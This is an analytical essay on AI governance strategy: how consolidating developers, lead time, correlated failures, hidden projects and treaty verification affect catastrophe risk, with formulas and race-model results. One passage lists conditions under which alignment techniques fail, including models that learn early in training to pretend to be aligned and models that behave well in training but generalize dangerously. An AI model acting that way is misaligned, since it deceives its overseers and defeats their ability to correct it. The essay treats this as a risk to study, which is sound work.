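The best way to gain time depends on how far behind the follower is. Suppose it needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. If it trails by four months, Gan's formula implies that a 10% cut in copying adds about 0.8 months and a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about 0.4. If it trails by eight months, the two figures swap. A close follower that would still need a long time to catch up must depend mostly on copying, so security against theft gains more time than restrictions on chips.

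A lead of a given length also reduces risk less if the dangerous period lasts longer. When Gan assumes that development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the leader can still pause for about 12 months, but its best pause leaves a global risk of 49% instead of 29%.

### If developers fail for the same reason

So far we have assumed that the outsiders' failures are independent of the bloc's. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance the world is "hard", meaning that the standard way of building AI produces uncontrollable systems above some level of capability. Each attempt has a 91% chance of failing in a hard world and a 1% chance otherwise. A single attempt still carries a 10% risk of failure, because 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10.

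With *n* attempts, the total risk is

0.1 × (1 − 0.09^*n*) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^*n*)

The next table compares this with independent failures and with an intermediate case, in which each attempt has a 46% chance of failing in a hard world and a 6% chance otherwise. Three attempts represent two outsiders and a bloc that is as risky as one member.

| Attempts | Independent causes | Partly shared causes | Mostly shared causes |
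|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 57.0% | 45.1% | 17.0% |
| Three | 27.1% | 23.7% | 12.7% |
| One | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Three, with half the chance of a hard world | 27.1% | 20.3% | 7.8% |

When developers mostly share the causes of failure, the number of attempts matters much less. Merging six developers lowers the total by 4.3 points instead of 29.9, and removing both outsiders afterwards lowers it by another 2.7 instead of 17.1.

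The bottom row shows what happens if research halves the chance that developers face an unsolved hard problem, and everyone uses the solution. With mostly shared causes, this lowers the total from 12.7% to 7.8%, a larger reduction than removing both outsiders. If the chance of an unsolved problem halves every eight months, 3.7 months of research would match removing both. With partly shared causes, removing both outsiders lowers the total by 13.7 points, while halving the chance of an unsolved problem lowers it by only 3.4.

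With mostly shared causes, research barely helps if the bloc keeps the solution secret and can't stop the outsiders. The total falls only from 12.7% to 12.6%, because in a hard world two outsiders without the solution will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Secrecy does less harm when the closure probability is 90%. The total then starts at 10.3%, and research lowers it to 6.6% if the bloc keeps the solution secret and 5.8% if it shares it. So lead time can be very valuable when failures have a common cause, but only if the bloc can either share what it learns or restrain those who don't use it.

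Because developers' failures share causes, the bloc's success is also evidence that the next developer will succeed. A first attempt has only a 9% chance of going well in a hard world, so if it does go well, the probability that the world is hard falls from 10% to 1%, and the next developer's risk falls from 10% to 1.9%. An 81% closure probability would reduce that risk by the same amount, but here the bloc has done nothing to the other developer. The correlation between any two developers' failures in this example is also 0.81. In general, if each developer has risk *r* and the correlation between any two developers' failures is ρ, one success lowers the next developer's risk to *r*(1 − ρ).

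An outsider benefits in this way only if it builds a similar system by similar methods. If the bloc succeeded because it spent a year on safety work that the outsider skipped, the bloc's success is much weaker evidence about the outsider's chances.

### Evidence that AI systems fail together

Nobody has observed a critical attempt, so the evidence on shared failures comes from ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence, comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set, with more choices per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with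 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. If that pattern continues, the systems most likely to be used in critical attempts will also make the most similar mistakes.

These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The total risk in the example depends instead on how much more likely one system is to fail if another has failed. A simulation of hiring by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the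 agreement between models may have been justified, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low with every model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The paper suggests three causes: training on much of the same internet text, similar training from human feedback, and similar architectures. These correlations are close to the 0.81 in the example above, but the resemblance means little because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two forecasters who gave every event a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reached that figure in different ways.

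*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the same problem affects much of this research. Two models may miss the same question because they share a flaw or because the question is hard. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed test results with item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

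In their second experiment, however, Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analyzed alone, because any question that all of them missed looked hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. A shared flaw is therefore hardest to detect when every available system has it. The researchers could not tell whether the models in their main dataset were independent or too alike for the method to detect their correlation. They also prove that a sufficiently detailed account of the questions can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

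In the two-world example, total risk is the same whether a hard world is one where alignment is difficult by any method or one where every developer has made the same avoidable mistake. But the best use of a bloc's lead depends on which it is. If developers share a mistake, the bloc could use its lead to try a different method, whereas if alignment is difficult by any method, switching wouldn't help much and the bloc would need the time to solve the underlying problem.

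### Evidence from safety methods

Developers might also fail together because they rely on the same safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

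- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but generalize in dangerous ways to new situations.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with these techniques. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do. Both would probably make AI less capable or more expensive. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them. They call their analysis exploratory,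 and it rests more on argument than on experiments.

This gives some reason to expect that racing developers would share weaknesses, since competition pushes all of them toward the same quick techniques. A bloc with a comfortable lead could use techniques that take longer. It would then be less likely to fail, but its success would be weaker evidence that outsiders still using the quick techniques would succeed too.

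A developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is higher when its safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The risk is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Among separate developers, one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so for a given risk from each developer, shared weaknesses lower the total risk and make the number of developers matter less.

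### Will outsiders copy the bloc?

*Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online essay, argues that advanced AI systems will probably all be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree. A failed training run would be very expensive, so developers who want to compete will copy the method that has already worked. If so, whether the first system is aligned would largely determine whether later ones are, and any lead time would be best spent on aligning the first.

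One commenter compares this to fighter planes in the Second World War. The German, British and Japanese designs differed in ways that mattered in combat, but they were all metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. Another commenter notes that the Manhattan Project developed two different bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work better, and both worked. The comparison with planes probably applies more to architectures than to alignment, because similar machines can differ in how carefully people tested them.

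Several other replies make the related objection that developers using the same algorithms may train their systems further on different data and for different tasks, which could change how well aligned they are. A second developer might also skip safety work that took the first one a lot of resources and did nothing for everyday performance. The essay's author replies that anyone building AI will care about alignment, and that copying the earlier method will be the easiest and least risky way to get it. This seems more plausible for a well-funded state laboratory than for a hidden project in a hurry, which might not know what safety work the bloc had done.

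Shared components are another possible cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis" that systems built on the same underlying model or trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. By this reasoning, an outsider that steals or distills the bloc's models would share more of the bloc's failures than one that does its own research. The outsider that steals or distills might still copy the models' abilities without their safeguards.

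Some sharing therefore seems likely, but the evidence doesn't show how much, and careless outsiders are the least likely to use the bloc's solutions. It would be unwise to rely on the mostly shared case, in which a few months of research reduce risk more than removing both outsiders.

### Conditions that favor each choice

The table assumes that the bloc could gain a few months of lead or remove one outsider at a similar cost.

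| Condition | More lead time does more good | One fewer outsider does more good |
|---|---|---|
| The bloc's present risk | High, with little safety work done | Low, after many months of work |
| Closure probability | Near certain; above about 85% in the four-month example | Low or doubtful |
| The outsider's risk | Low, around 2% | High, around 30% |
| Safety research | Still reduces hazard steadily | Has stalled or can't touch much of the hazard |
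| Causes of failure | Mostly shared, and outsiders use the bloc's solutions | Mostly separate, or outsiders ignore the solutions |
| The outsider's lag | Long, so removing it would add no time | Shortest of all, so removing it also lengthens the lead |

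## How long the bloc should wait when hidden projects may appear

The outsiders so far have been known developers with known lags, so the bloc could estimate when the nearest one would catch up. It can't do that for a project that nobody has found. Suppose, then, that the bloc has bound every developer it knows of, as a pact between the United States and China might, and that hidden projects make critical attempts at unpredictable times. On average, *v* of these attempts happen each month, and each carries risk *r*. (Earlier, *v* stood for the bloc's speed. From here on it is the arrival rate.)

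If the bloc does safety work for *T* months and then makes its own attempt, the total cumulative hazard is

*H* = *h*₀ × e^(−*gT*) + *v* × *r* × *T*

The first term is the bloc's remaining hazard, which shrinks as the bloc waits. The second is the hazard from hidden attempts during the wait, which grows by *v* × *r* every month. The formula assumes that once the bloc succeeds, its safe system ends the danger from hidden attempts.

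### The best waiting time

Another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more hazard from the bloc's attempt than hidden projects add. Safety work removes hazard at a rate of *g* × *h*₀ × e^(−*gT*) a month. The bloc should stop waiting when this has fallen to *v* × *r*, which happens at

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(*g* × *h*₀/(*v* × *r*))

In the running example, the bloc starts with a 10% risk, and its hazard halves every eight months. Suppose the rate of hidden attempts, *v*, is 1% a month, or about one every eight years.

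| Months of waiting | Bloc's own risk | Total risk, hidden attempts at 10% | Total risk, hidden attempts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 3.7% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 36 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 16.5% |

If hidden attempts carry a 10% risk, the best wait is about 26 months, and the total risk is 3.6%. If they carry a 30% risk, the best wait is about 13 months, and the total risk is about 7%. In that case, any wait longer than about 33 months is worse than not waiting at all. A five-year wait, for example, makes the bloc's own attempt almost free of risk but leaves a total risk of 16.5%.

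With hidden attempts at 10%, any wait between 16 and 38 months keeps the total within about half a point of the minimum, so the bloc doesn't need to find the best month exactly. Getting *v* × *r* roughly right matters more, because each doubling of that product shortens the best wait by eight months.

Waiting is never worthwhile if *v* × *r* is above *g* × *h*₀, a hazard of about 0.9% a month. Hidden attempts that each carry a 30% risk reach this threshold if one happens every 33 months on average. At 10% risk each, they reach it if one happens every 11 months.

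| Assumption | Hidden attempts at 10%: best wait, total risk | Hidden attempts at 30%: best wait, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 26 months, 3.6% | 13 months, 7.1% |
| The bloc starts at 75% | 55 months, 6.5% | 43 months, 15.0% |
| Safety work is a third as productive | 39 months, 7.1% | Under one month, 10.0% |
| Safety work can't touch 40% of the bloc's hazard | 20 months, 7.1% | 7 months, 9.3% |

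When safety research is slow and hidden projects add little danger, the bloc should wait longer because it still has a lot of hazard left to remove. But slow research also lowers the level of danger from hidden projects at which the bloc should not wait at all, to about 0.3% a month. Hidden attempts at 30% nearly reach that level.

Waiting adds less risk if the bloc's system might fail to end the danger, because some hidden attempts would be dangerous whether they came before or after the bloc's. With closure probability *c*, each month of waiting adds a hazard of only *c* × *v* × *r*. At a *c* of 50%, the best wait is eight months longer than if closure were certain. If *c* is zero, hidden projects are no reason for the bloc to hurry.

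The second term should also include any other dangers that a safe system would end. Astral Codex Ten points out that a long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that the agreement itself may collapse. It notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. For these reasons, it suggests that a delay should last decades at most.

### Why hidden attempts may become more frequent

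The formula treats *v* as constant, but *v* could rise while the bloc waits, because cheaper chips and better methods let more groups make a critical attempt.

More efficient methods could greatly weaken the limits in MIRI's proposed treaty. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, the 16 chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored would take about four years to reach its limit of 10^24 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, after five years the same chips could match what a 10^24-operation run achieves today in about six days.

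Suppose the arrival rate starts at 1% a month and doubles every year. If *b* is its monthly growth rate, the best wait becomes

*T* = ln(*g* × *h*₀/(*v*₀ × *r*))/(*g* + *b*)

where *v*₀ is the starting rate. The best wait falls from 26 months to 15 if hidden attempts carry a 10% risk, and from 13 to 8 if they carry 30%. A five-year wait becomes disastrous, with a total risk of 42% in the first case and 80% in the second. By then hidden attempts would be 32 times as frequent as at the start, which is probably too pessimistic, but the calculation shows how much a long halt depends on keeping the rate from growing.

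The rate could also fall, as inspectors get better at finding chips or hidden equipment wears out. The bloc can influence *v* partly through its choice of what to develop. The AI 2040 plan favors progress from larger training runs over progress from better algorithms, because a government can't recall a published idea the way it can switch off a data center. In one episode of the scenario, researchers find a promising way for AI to learn on the job from relatively little data. Because the plan requires research to be public, developers everywhere soon know about it. The AI Futures Project calls such a breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

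In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and inspectors from each country working in the other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. Secrecy would reduce the number of groups able to make a hidden attempt, but the two most capable groups could still make one.

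### How a pause shortens the time for detection

Secret work also gets faster during a two-country pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, growing computing power cuts a cheating follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

Gan gives the example of a standard that requires inspectors to discover cheating within a year, which suits the start of the pause. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower has already passed the leader.

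The next table extends this example, assuming that inspectors are equally likely to discover a secret advance in any month and begin with a 90% chance of finding it in time. The catch-up times are Gan's, and the other two columns follow from them.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Catch-up time | Chance of catching up undetected if monitoring stays the same | Average time to discovery needed to keep that chance at 10% |
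|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 10% | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 14% | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 19% | 3.7 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 26% | 3.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 33% | 2.5 months |

After two years, inspectors have to work about twice as fast to provide the same protection. The figures in the table are also for a leader that can respond immediately. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research and monitoring is unchanged, the chance of failure after two years is 49%.

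The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating also gets more expensive. Gan's model compares its cost with what each country gains by cooperating, and in the main example both countries would refuse to pay after month 18.9 of the pause. They would refuse after month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay in responding, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable through month 31.8, after which a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the planned restart at month 36.

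These dates depend on invented values for national power and survival, and Gan says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Still, AI 2040's planned pause, from 2035 to 2040, would outlast all of them, so its monitoring would have to get faster or cheaper over the years.

Deterrence can also fail if AI is very dangerous. When a resumed race would carry the 80% risk in Gan's simulation, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and the cheater knows this. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating until safety research has made a race more survivable. This takes 6.1 months in the simulation, and the agreement is workable only from then until month 10.4.

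A follower that catches up with a paused leader can still lose the race. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most capable AI first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. Catch-up time is the right deadline only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or coercion.

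The shrinking window also applies better to a government than to a small hidden group. A government that has been pausing openly could redirect its large, growing stock of chips. If a group can't buy new chips, its computing power wouldn't double every six months, though better algorithms could still speed up its work.

### What AI 2040 assumes about hidden projects

AI 2040 describes how governments that don't trust each other would look for hidden chips (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The largest buyers first declare their purchases, and each side sends inspectors to check. Within a year, the search covers every company with the equivalent of more than about 2,800 H100s, worth roughly $18 million. About 1% of the computing power sold remains untraced, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or because owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images help locate half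 of that. For the rest, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

A research supplement to the scenario estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating. A median estimate of the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The part of the scenario in which China does cheat assumes a hidden stock of about 500,000, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of which are doing AI research.

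Chip smuggling gives some sense of how quickly a hidden project could accumulate chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If each were as powerful as an H100, it would take three to four years at the median rate to accumulate the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. A government diverting chips from its own factories and data centers could probably go faster.

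The planners expect a hidden project to be slow because it would have little computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that a project with 1.5% of today's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's square-root rule gives a rough check. A project with 500,000 chips has one two-hundredth of the computing power that the rest of the world uses for AI research, so it would work about 14 times more slowly. Development that takes 18 months at full speed would take the project about 21 years, or about 12 years if it had 1.5 million chips. Leaked methods, which this estimate ignores, could shorten both times considerably.

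A hidden project could take a decade to reach superintelligence even though Gan's follower needs only 12 months and does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. The follower starts six months behind and covers most of the distance by copying, while the hidden project has to go far beyond anything that exists, with few chips. It could plausibly match a paused frontier within a year or two and then take many more years to get much further.

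Slow progress also gives the bloc more time to find a hidden project. If, for illustration, the chance of discovery were 20% each year, a ten-year project would finish undetected about 11% of the time, and a six-year project about 26% of the time. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists.

The planners are less confident about their model. They say their team had different intuitions about covert projects, they remain substantially uncertain, and further work could improve the analysis a good deal. The largest uncertainty may be how much progress depends on computing power. One reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is wrong, and small experiments can produce a much more efficient way to train AI, controlling 99% of the chips provides far less protection.

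### How MIRI's treaty handles hidden projects and states that refuse

Scher and colleagues expect secret projects and design their treaty for members that don't trust each other. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports and unusual electricity use. They would also rely on whistleblowers and on challenge inspections, which let one country demand access to a suspicious site in another. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence instead of having to accept an international body's findings.

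At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were running existing AI or training something new. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. The treaty would also ban research that could make verification fail. Inspectors can't detect such research by counting chips, so the coalition would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

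The coalition could add visa bans to its sanctions against states that refuse to join, and its export controls would cover AI chips and the equipment and materials for making them. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress any other developer, with direct disruption as a last resort. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods of building AI could make it less effective.

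In the waiting model, a 20-year halt keeps the total risk from hidden attempts below 5% only if they add less than 0.02% a month. If each attempt had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, they would have to happen less than once every 117 years on average. If almost every attempt would end in catastrophe, as MIRI expects of superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, the limit is one every 390 years. But someone that pessimistic about hidden attempts should be nearly as pessimistic about an open attempt made too early, so a halt that some projects evade could still be better than no halt.

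### Whether halting makes a hidden project more dangerous

A hidden project of a given size may be more dangerous in a world that has stopped developing AI. A reader of AI 2040 suggested that governments willing to adopt the plan might go further and destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the chip industry and training advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years.

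Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a covert project more powerful. A project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power and keeps improving their AI. After a decade without progress elsewhere, the same project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient. It could then be a few years from automating AI research, with no comparable AI to oppose it.

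Under the AI 2040 plan, Hamamoto reports, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. A hidden project with 500,000 would have about 0.25% of the world's computing power in 2029 and less than 0.001% five years later. Its share would stay the same if the world stopped adding computing power, and if the world dismantled its AI computers, the project might have the most powerful ones anywhere.

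The waiting model can include this by letting *r* fall as the bloc's defenses improve. With one hidden attempt every 100 months, each carrying a 30% risk, hidden projects add a hazard of 0.18 over a five-year halt. If the bloc instead kept advancing, and its AI halved the danger of hidden attempts each year, they would add only 0.05. Advancing would then be better if it added less than about a 12% risk of its own. It could easily add more, since the defenses would have to come from AI capable enough to be dangerous.

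The reader who proposed dismantling wasn't convinced that covert projects would be a serious problem. Governments afraid enough of AI to destroy their own chip factories would probably not want a secret program. The reader put the chance that spies would discover any such program at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. Chips may also wear out after about five years, and a hidden project couldn't replace them. Even a successful project would have to build new robots and data centers in plain sight because there would be few to take over, whereas in Plan A it might seize part of a huge existing robot economy.

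Another participant objected that fear doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Whatever limit two countries agree on, each can gain an advantage by secretly going slightly beyond it, and a country that fears AI more would agree to a lower limit first. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

Dismantling the supply chain would probably make hidden attempts rarer but each one more dangerous, so its effect on the monthly hazard depends on the product *v* × *r*. If it tripled the danger of each attempt from 10% to 30%, it would reduce the hazard only if it also cut the number of attempts per month by more than two-thirds. Kokotajlo's team has a model of such situations, and he doesn't think the answer is obvious.

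## How outsiders and the bloc itself change in response to consolidation

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that outsiders behave the same after the bloc forms. But an outside developer that faces one large program instead of several smaller rivals may cut back on safety to keep up, which could cancel the entire risk reduction from consolidation.

In the running example, the total risk before the merger is 57.0%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9^8, or 43.0%. After the merger, the bloc gets through with probability 0.95, and each of the two outsiders gets through with probability 1 − *r*′, where *r*′ is an outsider's new risk. The gain disappears when

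0.95 × (1 − *r*′)² = 0.9^8

Dividing by 0.95 and taking the square root gives 1 − *r*′ = 0.673, so *r*′ is about 33%. If each outsider's risk rises from 10% to 33%, the merger has achieved nothing. Even a perfectly safe bloc would only move this break-even point to 34%. The general formula is

*r*′ = 1 − (1 − *r*) × [(1 − *p*)^*m*/(1 − *q*)]^(1/*k*)

The merger removes 0.581 of cumulative hazard, and two outsiders cancel that reduction by adding 0.290 each. With more outsiders, a smaller increase from each is enough to cancel it.

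| Outsiders, at 10% each before the merger | Risk per outsider at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 15% |

With two outsiders, each one's hazard has to almost quadruple to cancel the merger's risk reduction, and this is true at other starting risks too. If every developer starts at 1.3%, the break-even point is 4.8%. Closure raises the break-even point. If the bloc goes first and its safe system has a 90% chance of preventing an outsider's catastrophe, each outsider's hazard would have to reach 60%.

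### Whether an outsider would take the gamble

Most formal models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly set capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival.

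Suppose an outsider can beat a bloc with a 5% risk only by accepting a 33% risk itself. Under these payoffs, winning would be worth 0.67 to the outsider, and letting the bloc win would be worth 0.95 × (1 − enmity). The outsider would prefer the gamble whenever enmity is above 0.29.

This comparison doesn't depend on how likely the outsider is to win. If the bloc wins whenever the outsider doesn't, a hostile outsider will prefer even a 5% chance of an outcome better than the bloc's victory to no chance at all. A long lead therefore doesn't deter a hostile outsider merely by making its victory unlikely. The outsider will be deterred only if cutting corners is hopeless or has drawbacks of its own, or if it finds the bloc's victory tolerable.

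Armstrong and colleagues show how the leader responds when everyone knows everyone else's capability. To draw level, the second team must set its safety below the leader's by the whole capability gap. That is worth doing only if the safety level it would be left with exceeds the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). The leader can rule this out by choosing

leader's safety = capability gap/enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, so it runs a 40% risk. With a gap of 0.5 or more, it can be completely safe, because the second team no longer gains by competing.

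A merger could change both the gap and the enmity between the bloc and outsiders. If it doubles both, perhaps because the outsiders see it as a bid for dominance and become more hostile, the bloc will be no more careful than the leading company was. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects partly because they expect such projects to reduce enmity, but a project that includes the main rival seems more likely to do so than one aimed against it.

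Having fewer teams usually reduces risk. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a merger that turns eight teams into three, with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, eight teams | Disaster risk, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 75% | 33% |
| Its own capability only | 78% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 78% | 53% |

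In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, however many teams there are, so the improvement comes entirely from greater care. This improvement would add to the gain from making fewer attempts.

The one exception is that having more teams can be safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 8, going from eight teams to three raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.4%. The increase is tiny because the risk was already very low.

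### What rivals know about each other

In the original model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also has two developers choosing how careful to be, but an advantage only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a "decisiveness" parameter.

Two developers who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover that they are close. In Emery and colleagues' main example, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, the developers are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. A bloc may therefore want outsiders to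 see how far ahead it is when its lead is long, but not when it is barely ahead.

Emery and colleagues also consider what happens if the losing developer's carelessness contributes to the danger. The more it contributes, the higher the risk, because losers tend to be weaker developers, who cut more corners. Each developer also has less reason to be careful when part of the danger depends on the other.

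In a perfectly decisive race with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's risk is 40% and the follower's is 70%. The follower's risk is harmless if it abandons its project after losing, but very dangerous if it finishes anyway. Widening the gap to 0.45 lowers the leader's risk to 10% and the follower's to 55%, which is still far above the 33% break-even point.

### When a lead makes the follower hurry

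*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about followers. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and its win doesn't carry that risk.

The choice depends on how bad a catastrophe is relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The thresholds below come from their formulas, assuming moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

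- When the two states are level, both race if *C* is below 0.8. Between 0.8 and 2.2, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 2.2 each pauses regardless.
- When the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, it pauses at any *C* from 0 upward. The laggard still races unless *C* is above 2.1.

Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for the second situation, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard races because it will almost certainly lose if both pause.

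In the model, the lead still lowers risk if both states would otherwise race. A racing laggard beats the paused frontrunner about 22% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 3.3%, compared with 15% when both race. But if the two states could have trusted each other enough to pause while level, the lead raises risk. The 3.3% figure also applies only if the race ends with the first success. If the laggard finishes its own project regardless, the risk is 15% again.

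The follower also hurries in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the leader stops at some distance above the safe level and waits until safety or its rival catches up. The follower goes at full speed until it draws level, and then both advance together no faster than safety does. The strength of the hazard determines which patterns can last:

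- If the hazard is low, only racing can last.
- If it is intermediate, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is high, pacing can last and universal racing can't.

In one intermediate example, a leader tries pacing while its rival is determined to race. The leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends with a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. If the rival would also pace once it caught up, the leader would do better by slowing down.

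In this model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a follower that rushes does no harm until it catches up. The running example instead assigns every outsider its own risk. The model's assumption fits dangers that appear only at the frontier, but a careless developer could still cause a catastrophe by building something the bloc has already built safely.

If safety work is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would take too long. A bloc that forms late, with many unsolved safety problems, may therefore be less willing to slow down than one that forms early.

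Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard is intermediate. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, one firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

### Whether fear of catastrophe slows anyone down

Roussel and colleagues find that states pause once they consider a catastrophe bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear doesn't slow a race that has already begun. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. The harm from a catastrophe is the same whichever option a player chooses, so it cancels out of the decision.

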